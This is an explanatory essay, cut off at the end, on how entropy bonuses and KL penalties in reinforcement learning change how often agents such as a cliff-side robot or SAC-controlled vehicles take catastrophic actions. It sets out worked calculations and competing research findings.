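# Entropy bonuses, KL penalties and the avoidance of rare catastrophic actions

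## How entropy and KL terms shape what an agent does

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Many of these methods add a further term to the reward during training. An entropy bonus rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. A KL penalty (named after Kullback and Leibler, who introduced the measure it uses) reduces the reward as the agent's behaviour departs from a reference, which in language-model training is often the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. Engineers mostly add these terms because they help the agent learn. But both terms also change how often the agent does things it should never do, and researchers disagree about whether this change is an improvement.

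### A robot beside a cliff

Suppose a robot has to walk to a charging dock along the edge of a cliff. Its state is the situation it is in, here the square of ground under it. In each state it has several actions available, and its policy is a rule that gives each of those actions a probability. Every step costs one point; a fall costs 20 points and ends the walk. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, so a robot ten steps short of the dock that walks straight there has a return of −10. (In tasks that go on indefinitely, designers multiply each reward by a discount factor, gamma, once for every step of delay, which keeps the sum finite.)

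The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there. The value of an action, Q, is the return it can expect after taking that action. If the robot is ten steps from the dock and walks sensibly after its next step, a step along the edge has Q = −10. A step inland has Q = −12, because the robot must go in and come back out, and a step over the edge has Q = −20.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy here walks along the edge every time. More generally, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that when an agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, at least one of the best policies has no randomness. Any randomness that remains at the end of training therefore needs a source other than the task reward, and an entropy bonus is the most direct one.

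### The entropy bonus

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a policy is in a given state:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and the sum runs over all available actions. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log k, when k actions are equally likely. The entropy-regularized objective adds it to the reward at every step:

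maximize the expected sum of gamma^t × [ reward at step t + alpha × H(π) at step t ]

The weight alpha is the training temperature. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for robot control, maximizes an objective of this kind. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) notes that this objective reduces to that of ordinary reinforcement learning as alpha goes to zero. Because the objective adds reward and entropy together, doubling every reward changes the best policy exactly as halving alpha would. A badly chosen alpha can ruin performance, so later versions of SAC tune it automatically.

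For a single state with fixed action values, a few lines of calculus give the best policy. The task is to maximize Σ π(a) Q(a) − alpha Σ π(a) log π(a), on condition that the probabilities sum to one. Attach a multiplier λ to that condition, differentiate with respect to each π(a), and set the result to zero:

Q(a) − alpha (log π(a) + 1) + λ = 0

So log π(a) equals Q(a)/alpha plus a constant that is the same for every action, and therefore

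π(a) = exp(Q(a)/alpha) / Σ exp(Q(b)/alpha)

where the lower sum runs over all actions b. This is the softmax policy, also known as the Boltzmann policy. For the robot's three actions it gives the following probabilities.

| Action | Q | Probability at alpha = 1 | Probability at alpha = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −10 | 88.1% | 59.2% |
| Inland | −12 | 11.9% | 35.9% |
| Over the edge | −20 | 0.004% | 4.9% |

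The ratio between any two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference in their values divided by alpha. At alpha = 1 the robot steps off the cliff about once in 25,000 choices, and at alpha = 4 about once in 21.

The policy that walks off a cliff one time in 21 is optimal for reward plus entropy. At alpha = 4 it scores −7.90 on that combined measure, while the best policy that never steps off scores −8.10. Increasing the penalty for falling to any finite value would not bring the probability of falling to zero. The slope of −p log p becomes infinite as p approaches zero, so giving an action a small enough probability adds more in entropy than it loses in expected reward. This is why, as Eysenbach and Levine observe, these policies have a non-zero chance of taking every action.

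With many states the same formula holds, except that Q must also include the entropy the agent will collect later. The resulting soft value is the expected return plus the weighted future entropy. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard expression for the soft value of a state, alpha × log Σ exp(Q(b)/alpha). If a state offers k equally good actions worth v each, this equals v + alpha log k. At alpha = 4, a square with three equally good moves is worth 4.4 points more than a square with only one, enough to justify a detour of four steps. An entropy bonus therefore changes where the robot goes as well as how randomly it moves, and it can lead the robot towards danger or away from it, depending on where the extra options lie.

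### The KL penalty

KL divergence measures how far one policy departs from another:

KL(policy || reference) = Σ policy(a) log [ policy(a) / reference(a) ]

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The order of the policies matters because the divergence is an average over the actions of the first policy.

Suppose an agent can either step over the edge or take one other action. If the reference steps over once in a million choices and the policy does so once in a hundred, KL(policy || reference) is about 0.082 and KL(reference || policy) is about 0.010. If the reference instead steps over once in a trillion choices, the first figure rises to 0.220 and the second stays at about 0.010. If the reference never steps over, KL(policy || reference) is infinite.

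A KL penalty puts the policy first, so it penalizes an agent for doing what the reference would almost never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, call this order "safety-conscious" for that reason. The opposite order penalizes an agent for abandoning what the reference does, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains in its comparison of the two for mathematical reasoning. Researchers often call the first order mode-seeking and the second mode-covering. These labels are rough, since Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, links the difference to cases in which the model is not flexible enough to match its target.

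Language model training uses both orders of the KL divergence. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, minimizes the divergence with the data distribution first. A model that gave zero probability to any sequence in its training data would incur an infinite loss, so pretraining produces what *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as "broad, permissive support". (The support of a policy is the set of actions with probability above zero.) Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then puts the policy first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the penalty at that stage applies only where the model places probability. The model can therefore drop some of its old habits with little penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for new ones that were very unlikely under the reference policy.

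The best policy under a KL penalty with weight beta follows from the same calculus as before:

π(a) is proportional to reference(a) × exp(reward(a)/beta)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation and describes the result as the reference policy, exponentially tilted by the reward. The robot can be given a careful reference policy that divides its choices evenly between the edge and the inland path and steps over the edge once in a million. With the Q column as the reward and beta = 4, the robot walks along the edge 62% of the time and inland 38% of the time, and it steps off about once in ten million choices. With an entropy bonus of the same weight, it stepped off once in 21 choices.

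That protection depends on both the reward and the reference. If a faulty sensor scores a fall at +40, the exponential multiplies the tiny reference probability by so much that the robot steps off the cliff 25% of the time. An action with a reference probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, whatever its reward.

An entropy bonus turns out to be a KL penalty with a particular reference. If the reference is uniform, giving each of k actions the probability 1/k, then

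KL(policy || uniform) = log k − H(policy)

The KL divergence of a policy from the uniform policy over k actions equals log k minus the policy's entropy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this to show that, because log k is constant, penalizing divergence from a uniform policy is the same as rewarding entropy, with the KL coefficient beta equal to the entropy coefficient alpha. An entropy bonus therefore pulls the agent towards the uniform policy, under which the robot steps off the cliff a third of the time. Control theorists had the exponential formula by 2007, and according to Dymetman, language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

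Conversely, every KL penalty contains an entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative of any KL divergence into the policy's entropy plus the average of log reference(a) over the policy's own actions. The second term favours whatever the reference favours. If the reference gives every action some probability, then so does the best policy. The paper presents this as an advantage because it stops a model from collapsing onto a few outputs, but it is a drawback when there is an action that must never happen.

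### Training temperature and sampling temperature

The word "temperature" has a second meaning, and discussions of safety often confuse the two. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The network computes a score, the logit, for each candidate token. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the probability of a token as proportional to exp(logit/T), where T is the sampling temperature. Raising T shifts probability from the most likely token towards less likely ones. A token that is a million times less likely than the top token at T = 1 is only a thousand times less likely at T = 2.

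The formula has the same form as the softmax policy, but alpha applies during training and T applies afterward. Because alpha is part of the training objective, it affects the network's final weights and, through the soft value, which situations the agent heads for. T changes no weights. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that temperature "does not change what the model knows". Anyone running the model can change T between requests, or set it close to zero and get the most probable token nearly every time.

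Reinforcement learning trains a language model on text that the model itself generates, and engineers have to choose a sampling temperature T for generating it. At T = 1 the text comes from the model's own policy, but *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows that at any other setting it comes from a different distribution. The sampling temperature used during training can therefore affect the weights through the data.

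A trained agent does not have to choose its actions at random. It can always take the most probable action, which is called the mode of its policy. In the table above, the mode is to walk along the edge at both values of alpha, so a robot trained with an entropy bonus and then run on its mode would not step off the edge from that square. A claim that entropy makes an agent dangerous or safe has to specify whether the agent samples from its policy or follows the mode.

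### Why designers want randomness

Entropy bonuses are usually added to encourage exploration. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find out that another one is better. Haarnoja and colleagues report that the entropy term makes an agent explore more widely while still giving up on clearly unpromising options, and that it speeds up learning considerably. They add that when several actions look equally good, the policy spreads its probability evenly across them.

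Entropy bonuses can also make learning more stable. SAC gave similar results from one random starting point to the next, when comparable algorithms of the time often did not. KL terms help in a different way, by limiting how far the policy may move in a single update, as in proximal policy optimization. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from the use of KL terms to encourage random behaviour.

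Users of language models may also want varied output, such as a second draft, and a model that has learned to give a single high-scoring answer to each request is of limited use to them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself pushes a model towards giving a single answer. On this account, a KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, either by adding randomness or by keeping the model close to the pretrained one.

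Eysenbach and Levine question some of these arguments for entropy. They note that ordinary reinforcement learning can also train random policies, and that many papers that praise entropy for exploration then evaluate the policy with its randomness switched off. They also ask why solving an easier but *wrong* optimization problem should yield a good solution to the right one. Their own defence of entropy is that designers seldom know the true reward. If a cookie is in one of two jars, a policy that always looks in the left jar may never find it, but a random policy eventually will. The argument works in this example, but it assumes that a wrong try does little harm and that the agent can try again.

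### Rare actions over many tries

A catastrophic action breaks that assumption. It is an action whose harm is so large or irreversible that even a small probability of it matters. How small is small enough depends on how often the agent faces the choice. If each try carries a probability p of the catastrophic action, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n tries is

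1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is one in a million and n is a million, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, because the probability of avoiding disaster on every try is 0.999999 raised to the millionth power, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.5% after 100,000 tries and 95% after three million. The cliff robot at alpha = 1, which has a 1 in 25,000 chance of falling each time it chooses, reaches even odds of a fall after about 17,000 such choices.

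The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is a strong assumption. If thousands of copies of one model meet the same unusual request on the same day, they will tend to fail together. The expected number of failures is still n × p, but clustering usually makes the chance of at least one failure lower than the formula gives, and the number of failures higher when any occur.

Researchers have drawn three different lessons about safety from entropy and KL terms. The first is that entropy keeps an agent from ruling out dangerous actions. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that it can even draw an agent towards states from which it cannot recover. The second, from Massiani and colleagues, is that entropy combined with a large enough penalty for failure steers an agent away from danger, because dangerous states leave it few safe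 actions. The third is that safety comes from keeping the agent close to a policy that people already trust. Cohen and colleagues start from this principle but show that it can fail when the reference policy only imitates the trusted one.

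## The view that entropy bonuses keep dangerous actions possible

Li, Yang and Zhang (2019) warn in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* that a softmax policy may be unsafe because it leaves noticeable probability even on "really terrible and dismissible" actions. An engineer could address this by having the trained agent always take its most probable action, but an entropy bonus can also change which action is most probable. The critics' best evidence concerns this second effect.

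### How large a gap keeps unsafe actions rare

Take a state with n equally good safe actions and m unsafe actions, each worth D less. Only differences in value matter to a softmax policy, so the total probability of doing something unsafe is

m exp(−D/alpha) / [ n + m exp(−D/alpha) ]

For this to stay at or below some small number delta, the ratio of unsafe to safe probability, (m/n) exp(−D/alpha), must be at most delta/(1 − delta). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

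D ≥ alpha × [ ln(m/n) + ln((1 − delta)/delta) ]

If there are as many unsafe actions as safe ones and delta is one in a million, the first logarithm is zero and the second is 13.8. At alpha = 0.2, the unsafe actions must then be worth at least 2.8 points less than the safe ones. With that gap fixed, the agent does something unsafe about once in a trillion choices at alpha = 0.1, about once in a thousand at 0.4, and about 6% of the time at 1. The risk rises this fast because doubling alpha takes the square root of the odds of an unsafe action. An engineer who raises alpha to speed up exploration without changing the penalties can therefore turn a negligible risk into a routine one. Massiani and colleagues, who on the whole defend entropy, found the same effect in a small grid with a cliff, where a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty. The penalty therefore has to grow with alpha.

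With a Shannon entropy bonus, no finite penalty can reduce an action's probability to zero, but some other measures of randomness do allow exact zeros, as *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) points out that the softmax policy puts more probability on bad actions as the number of actions grows, and proves that its shortfall against the best ordinary policy grows with the logarithm of that number.

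But the required gap grows only logarithmically, which supports the opposing view. At alpha = 0.2, reducing the probability of an unsafe action from one in a million to one in a trillion requires raising the gap only from 2.8 to 5.5. If there were a thousand unsafe actions for every safe one, the gap would need to be another 1.4 larger. A designer who can describe the danger in the reward could set the penalty at 50, and the softmax floor would then be too low to matter over any realistic number of tries.

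All of this assumes that the agent estimates D correctly. In practice, D is the difference between two outputs of a neural network trained on experience. If the agent has never encountered the danger, the network may rate the unsafe actions as highly as the safe ones. Half of the agent's choices in the example are then unsafe, however large the penalty in the reward function. A low alpha magnifies the effect of such errors. If the network overrates the unsafe actions by one point, the odds of an unsafe choice rise 148-fold at alpha = 0.2 but only 2.7-fold at alpha = 1. The argument from the floor is therefore strongest where the agent knows about the danger but the penalty is modest compared with alpha.

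### One entropy target for every state

The formula favours a small alpha, but people who use SAC seldom choose alpha directly. They choose a target entropy, and the algorithm adjusts alpha to meet it. Haarnoja and colleagues, who introduced this method, set SAC the task of maximizing return on condition that the policy's average entropy stays at or above the target. Alpha is the Lagrange multiplier on that condition, which is to say the price of falling short. Alongside the usual updates, SAC takes small steps to reduce

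J(alpha) = alpha × (average entropy − target)

The slope of J with respect to alpha is the quantity in brackets. Alpha falls when the policy is more random than the target, which gives reward more weight, and rises when the policy is less random.

A robot's actions are usually continuous numbers, such as motor torques, so their entropy is calculated from a probability density and can be negative. A policy spread evenly over an interval of length L has entropy ln L, which is 0.69 for the whole range from −1 to 1 and −1 for an interval of length 0.37. The usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, or −1 for a single motor, but engineers do adjust it. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), in which SAC steers an underwater robot along a pipeline, sets the target at −1.8 and keeps alpha from dropping below 0.018. At that minimum, with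 equal numbers of safe and unsafe actions, a value gap of 0.25 is enough to reduce unsafe choices to one in a million.

Suppose the only safe actions in one state lie between −0.1 and 0.1. A policy that never leaves this window has an entropy of at most ln 0.2, or −1.61, which is below the default target of −1. Any policy that meets the target in this state must put at least 11.5% of its probability outside the window. SAC normally uses a bell-shaped (Gaussian) policy, and one centred on the window would have to put about 26% outside to meet the target.

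Haarnoja and colleagues foresaw this. They call forcing the entropy to a fixed value "a poor solution", because the agent should be free to explore where the best action is uncertain and stay precise where it is clear, so they constrain only the average entropy. In principle, this lets the policy be precise enough in the narrow states. If those states take up a tenth of the agent's time, the policy's entropy can drop to about −2.5 there, low enough that a Gaussian leaves the window only once in a million choices, provided the entropy averages about −0.84 elsewhere.

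However, SAC uses one alpha for all states. The policy becomes precise in a dangerous state only if the learned values there fall off steeply relative to an alpha that other states helped set. If the policy becomes precise in many states, the average entropy drops below the target and alpha rises everywhere, including in the states where random actions are most dangerous.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, criticize the method as a "one-size-fits-all assumption" that treats every situation as needing the same randomness. This overstates what the constraint requires, but it fairly describes the single alpha. Their own method trains one network to predict future reward and another to predict future entropy, and gives the agent an entropy budget for a whole trajectory, which it can divide among the steps in any way. For two simulated walking robots, which are prone to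 fall over when their actions are too random, they reduced the randomness by making the per-step allowance 20 times as negative as usual. On the humanoid their method scored 12,542, against 10,829 for the algorithm they built on and 9,336 for SAC. Some of that gain may come from the stricter allowance rather than the budgeting.

*Optimal operation of cryogenic calorimeters through deep reinforcement learning* (2023) found a related problem in a physics laboratory's simulator. The entropy target kept SAC's policy from narrowing below a certain width, so the policy could not settle on features narrower than that, even when the value network had already learned where they were. Gradually lowering the target during training solved the problem. It had only reduced the detector's performance somewhat and put nobody in danger, but a narrow band of safe actions would pose the same difficulty.

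With discrete actions the default is more extreme. *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual target as 98% of the maximum entropy. In a game with nine actions, the best action could then have a probability of at most about 21% if the target held in every state. Suppose one of the nine is deadly in every state. A policy that never takes it and picks evenly among the other eight reaches only 95% of the maximum entropy, so to meet the target the agent has to take the deadly action at least 3.1% of the time on average. No penalty can lower that minimum, because the constraint is on entropy and alpha will rise until the policy satisfies it.

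Researchers disagree about whether a bad target explains why SAC often does poorly with discrete actions. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) attributes this to the target and proposes lowering it on a schedule. In its tests on the Atari games MsPacman and Battlezone, alpha fell exponentially with a target of 1% of the maximum but showed no long-term decline with a target of 50%. Zhou and colleagues instead blame unstable policies and underestimated action values. In the game Asterix, they saw the policy's entropy collapse early in training and recover later without improving the score. *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Methods for Soft Actor-Critic in Discrete-Action Domains* (2024) describes a case in which too much exploration makes alpha collapse, after which the policy's updates become unstable. The automatic method can therefore leave too little randomness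 as well as too much. Where safety is critical, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a more conservative target or a separate safety layer.

The target also depends on the units an engineer uses to measure actions. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, consider an action limited to the range from −0.005 to 0.005. Its maximum entropy is ln 0.01, or about −4.6, so the default target of −1 is unreachable and alpha grows towards infinity. The agent ends up choosing at random because its actions are measured in large units.

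The choice of action units can also distort the agent's incentive to avoid failure. Suppose the policy for a robot with six motors has entropy at the default target of −6, with alpha = 0.2 and gamma = 0.99. The entropy term then subtracts 1.2 points at every step, for a discounted total of 120 points over an endless run. A fall that ends the episode also ends those deductions, so the first 120 points of any penalty for falling only cancel an incentive to fall that the entropy term created. With discrete actions, entropy is never negative, so the entropy term favors staying alive instead.

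### Why the agent's first choice can be wrong

Making the agent always take its most probable action does not remove its bias towards states with many options, which Mohammadpour and colleagues show can be very strong. For example, an agent might choose between a door that leads straight out and a door to a room with n exits, where every route gives the same reward. With an entropy bonus, it takes the direct door with probability 1/(n + 1), so with 99 exits it enters the room 99% of the time. Mohammadpour and colleagues call this "gravitation towards regularization" and propose dividing alpha by the logarithm of the number of actions in each state.

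Zhang and colleagues ask what happens when the state that leaves more room for varied actions is the worse one. In their toy problem, the agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, and zero or a positive number takes it to a bad one. It then picks a second number. In the good state, a number within 0.1 of zero earns 1 point and any other number loses 20. In the bad state, every number loses 1 point. To maximize reward, the agent should go to the good state and aim for zero.

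With alpha = 1, the soft value of each state is the logarithm of an integral, which here reduces to the width of each range of actions times the exponential of its reward:

V(good) = ln(0.2 × e^1 + 1.8 × e^−20) = −0.61

V(bad) = ln(2 × e^−1) = −0.31

Discounting by gamma = 0.99 turns these into −0.603 and −0.304, so the bad state still has the higher value. Its reward is 2 points lower, but in the good state the agent must keep its actions within a window a tenth as wide, which reduces entropy by ln 10, or about 2.3 points.

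An exact softmax policy would go to the bad state about 57% of the time, but SAC went there almost always. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it has to favor one side, and the peak of SAC's Gaussian was in the middle of the wrong half. A Gaussian also fits a sharp-edged window poorly, and under the policies SAC learned, Zhang and colleagues calculate a lower discounted value for the good state (−1.70) than for the bad one (−0.49). Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which they ran with no entropy bonus, learned the right side. Running SAC on its mean action, as Haarnoja and colleagues did in their evaluations, would not help here, because the mean is in the wrong half.

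In this problem, SAC prefers the bad state only when alpha is above about 0.87, so it would choose correctly at alpha = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues reply that for any alpha above zero, one can rebuild the problem so that the agent still chooses wrongly, either by multiplying every reward by alpha or by moving the bad state's reward closer to the good one's. That is true, but the mistake gets smaller as alpha falls. At alpha = 0.2, the agent would prefer the bad state only if that state gave at least 0.54 points, compared with 1 for the good state.

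The toy problem is also an odd basis for an argument about danger, because its one severe outcome, the loss of 20 points, is possible only in the good state. By going to the bad state, the agent accepts a small, certain loss and avoids the large one. Somebody who cared mainly about avoiding disaster might approve. If the agent lost 20 points in the bad state instead of 1, that state's soft value would be −19.3 and the agent would avoid it.

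An entropy bonus can outweigh the known penalty for a catastrophe only if the agent can collect the bonus for a long time before the penalty arrives. Zhang and colleagues describe control tasks like this, in which only a narrow set of actions keeps the machine on course and small departures add up to a failure it cannot recover from. Suppose a machine drifts towards a crash for 50 steps, and at each step it has ten times as wide a choice of actions as it would have on the proper course. At alpha = 1 and gamma = 0.99, the drift earns 91 more points of entropy bonus, and discounting cuts the crash penalty to 61% of its face value. Leaving other rewards aside, drifting gives a higher return than staying on course for any crash penalty below 150, or below 30 at alpha = 0.2. Penalties of these sizes are ordinary in robot training.

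### A trap that fits any task

Zhang and colleagues then generalize the toy problem into an "entropic bifurcation extension", which can be applied to any state s in any task with continuous actions. The extension inserts a new state between s and each state that can follow it. The actions available in each inserted state fall into two intervals. Any action in the first leads to the original next state, and any action in the second leads to a new dead end from which the agent cannot return.

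If the first interval has width w1 and its actions are worth Q1, and the second has width w2 and value Q2, the antechamber's soft value is

V = alpha × ln( w1 exp(Q1/alpha) + w2 exp(Q2/alpha) )

The builder of the extension chooses both widths and the reward at the dead end. A wide interval leading to a mediocre dead end raises an antechamber's soft value, and a narrow way through lowers it, so the builder can give each antechamber any soft value. The agent's policy at s depends only on the differences between those values. The builder can therefore choose the probability of each action at s and set the corresponding antechamber's soft value to alpha times the logarithm of that probability.

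The main theorem follows from this. For any task, any state s and any distribution over the actions there, some extension of the task makes that distribution the best policy at s for reward plus entropy, and leaves the policy in all the other original states unchanged. The extension can also leave the best policy unchanged for an agent that maximizes reward alone. Such an agent never chooses a dead end that is worth less than the way through, so a suitable reward for passing through each antechamber is enough. Corollary 5.7 applies the construction to every state at once. In the resulting task, the best policy under the entropy objective has the same return as the worst policy in the original task, while the best policy for reward alone has the same return as before.

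The result describes what agents converge to, so more data or better exploration would not help. If the original reward heavily penalizes catastrophes, the worst policy will be one that runs into them, and the corollary covers that case too. But the theorem proves only that such tasks exist. The proof constructs the antechambers using full knowledge of alpha and of every reward, and the theorem does not estimate how often natural tasks have the same structure.

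It also does not contradict the defenders of entropy. Massiani and colleagues look for a penalty large enough to make unsafe actions rare for a given task and alpha, while Zhang and colleagues look for a task that defeats a given penalty and alpha. A designer who knows the task can use the first result, but one who has to pick a penalty before knowing what the agent will meet should worry about the second.

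### The vehicle, the quadrotor and the quadruped

Zhang and colleagues tested whether natural tasks have this shape by comparing SAC at alpha = 0.2 with PPO in six simulated environments, with five random starting points each. Three were hard control problems, in which a wheeled vehicle had to follow a curved track at high speed, a quadrotor had to follow a straight path with direct control of its four rotors, and a four-legged robot had to walk by moving eight joints. SAC did worse than PPO on all three. On the quadrotor, SAC learned quickly with a simplified physics model but always failed with a realistic one, where PPO succeeded.

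SAC and PPO differ in much more than the entropy term, so to isolate its effect, Zhang and colleagues trained a second value network alongside SAC's own, on the same experience but without entropy. They then compared the two networks at critical moments. When the vehicle was about to leave the track, the soft values, which include entropy, were highest for an action that took it further off, because the states there permitted a wide range of actions. The values without entropy were higher for a small region of actions that steered back and braked, and PPO had learned one of these. The quadrotor results were similar. SAC did not push upward when it needed to and could not counteract gravity, whereas PPO gave more thrust to the rear motor and returned to the path.

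They also modified SAC. Their variant, SAC-AdaEnt, samples several actions in each state and measures how closely the soft and plain values agree. It trains the policy on the soft values, as usual, unless the two differ too much, in which case it uses the plain values. This is better evidence than the comparison with PPO, because most of the algorithm stays the same. The table gives average returns, where higher is better, and their standard deviations. Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, is a standard test on which SAC does well.

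| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, alpha = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic alpha | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

On the quadrotor, the switch roughly halved the loss and made the results much more consistent. On the vehicle, the average improved, but the scores vary so widely that the gain is less certain. The same change helped soft Q-learning, another algorithm with an entropy bonus, on both tasks. Automatic tuning of alpha is not a substitute for this change, because it helped on the vehicle but hurt on the quadrotor, and it never outperformed PPO on the hard tasks. This fits the criticism of using a single alpha, since automatic tuning, unlike SAC-AdaEnt, does not decide state by state.

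Zhang and colleagues do not offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical fix. Comparing the two sets of values requires seeing the whole range of actions in each state, which they call unrealistic in high dimensions. They add that reducing the influence of entropy may offset its benefits. With SAC-AdaEnt, the hopper's average return fell slightly and the spread of its returns nearly tripled.

SAC clearly beat PPO in the other three environments: the hopper, a two-link arm that must swing itself upright and balance (Acrobot), and a navigation task with a wall between the agent and its goal (Obstacle2D). Zhang and colleagues attribute these successes to the same distortion. In Obstacle2D, moving straight towards the goal brings immediate reward, so PPO got stuck in front of the wall, while the soft values led SAC around its ends. The hopper leaned into a risky forward posture that had a lower plain value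 than the alternatives at that stage of training, but led to faster hopping. A failed gamble does no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot, or any agent whose mistakes are permanent, would have to survive its failed attempts before it could benefit from a successful one.

The vehicle and quadrotor experiments do not settle whether a severe penalty for failure would have kept SAC on course. The vehicle lost reward in proportion to its distance from a moving goal and from the track, and the quadrotor in proportion to its distance from a target and its tilt. Neither reward function contained a special penalty for crashing, so the entropy bonus was competing only with a gradual loss of reward. A real quadrotor that behaved as SAC's did would crash, and a real car might too, but the scores are returns, not counts of crashes. Of the six environments, only Obstacle2D has a large explicit penalty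 for a collision, 200 points for hitting the wall, and SAC won there.

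## The view that entropy bonuses make agents safer

Researchers who think entropy bonuses make agents safer assume a large penalty for failure, which the vehicle and quadrotor tasks lacked. With such a penalty, an agent has to avoid most actions near a danger, so it cannot vary its behaviour much there and receives less entropy bonus than it would farther away. Its tendency to seek states with many options, which Zhang and colleagues blame for SAC's failures, then leads it away from the danger.

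### Cliff walking

A standard textbook exercise shows how randomness can keep an agent away from an edge. The agent crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff between them. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. During training the agent acts at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. The Q-learning algorithm rates each action as if the agent will make no random moves afterwards. It learns the shortest route, along the edge, and random moves sometimes send the agent over. Another algorithm, SARSA, takes later random moves into account when rating each action, so it learns a longer route further from the edge and loses fewer points during training.

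SARSA's caution improves its expected score. With four possible moves, the agent makes a random step towards the cliff one time in forty. Over ten squares along the edge, this gives a 22% chance of falling, or an expected loss of about 22 points, while a detour of a few steps loses far fewer. If the engineer gradually reduces the random moves to zero, the risk disappears and SARSA returns to the edge.

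A reward for randomness produces a similar detour for a different reason. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, tested G-learning, an algorithm that penalizes the agent for departing from a uniform policy and relaxes the penalty as training goes on. On a cliff where the penalty for falling was only 5 points, it kept away from the edge even better than a version of SARSA did. Beside the cliff, the agent has to rule out stepping off, so it incurs a larger penalty for departing from uniform than it does in the open, where random steps do little harm. This caution fades during training because, as the penalty shrinks, the learned values approach those of ordinary reinforcement learning, for which the best route is along the edge.

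### Counting the viable actions

Massiani and colleagues give a general account of this effect, using a branch of control theory called viability theory. A state is viable if some policy can avoid failure forever from there, and the viability kernel is the set of all such states. A car doing 100 kilometres an hour ten metres from a wall has not crashed yet, but it is outside the kernel because no action will stop it in time. A viable action keeps the agent inside the kernel, and a safe policy takes only viable actions. Since the maximum entropy over k actions is ln k, every safe policy satisfies

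H(π) ≤ ln(number of viable actions)

A safe agent can have little entropy in a state with few viable actions, which lowers that state's soft value. States that tend to lead there also have lower soft value, though the effect weakens with distance.

Massiani and colleagues first tried this on a small grid called the fenced cliff. Three squares in the middle of the bottom row are the cliff, the right-hand column is the target, and the agent loses 1 point for each step outside the target. A fence removes every move into the cliff, so a square beside the cliff offers three moves instead of four. The maximum entropy there is ln 3 (1.10) instead of ln 4 (1.39), so the agent loses up to 0.29 × alpha per step. Crossing one row higher takes one extra step and avoids three of these squares. At alpha = 4, this detour saves up to 3.5 points and loses 1. At alpha = 0.2, it saves at most 0.17, so it is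 not worth taking.

As alpha rose, the most likely path moved further from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. An agent that started on the left and maximized only entropy headed for the top-left corner and avoided the target, because reaching it meant passing the fence. Massiani and colleagues prove that a higher alpha never reduces the total discounted entropy of the best safe policy. They also claim that such a policy tolerates more noise, which they support with an explanation and experiments but do not prove.

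An agent rewarded only for entropy can learn to stay alive. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent that lost energy with every step, could eat at four food sources, and could no longer move once its energy ran out. It maximized only the variety of its future actions. Death would leave it with a single action forever, and therefore no entropy, so it learned to eat. When its energy was low, it went to the food with almost no randomness. An entropy bonus therefore need not make an agent equally careless everywhere, which is a common worry, because the agent can give up entropy now to have more of it later.

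The effect depends on how the designer measures randomness. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that if the agent minimizes its KL divergence from a uniform policy over the available actions, it has no preference for states with more actions. Choosing evenly among three moves along the fence would then score zero, just like choosing evenly among four moves in the open, so the agent would have no reason to keep away from the fence. Without the fence, all four moves are available and one of them is ruinous. Avoiding that move adds a KL penalty of ln(4/3), or about 0.29, at every step there, so the agent has a reason to keep its distance, as it did in G-learning.

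### What a penalty for failure guarantees

Few real tasks restrict the agent to viable actions, and an agent that learns by trial and error does not know in advance which actions are viable. Designers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent fails. For agents without an entropy bonus, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that some finite penalty always makes the best policy safe, and that a larger one does no harm.

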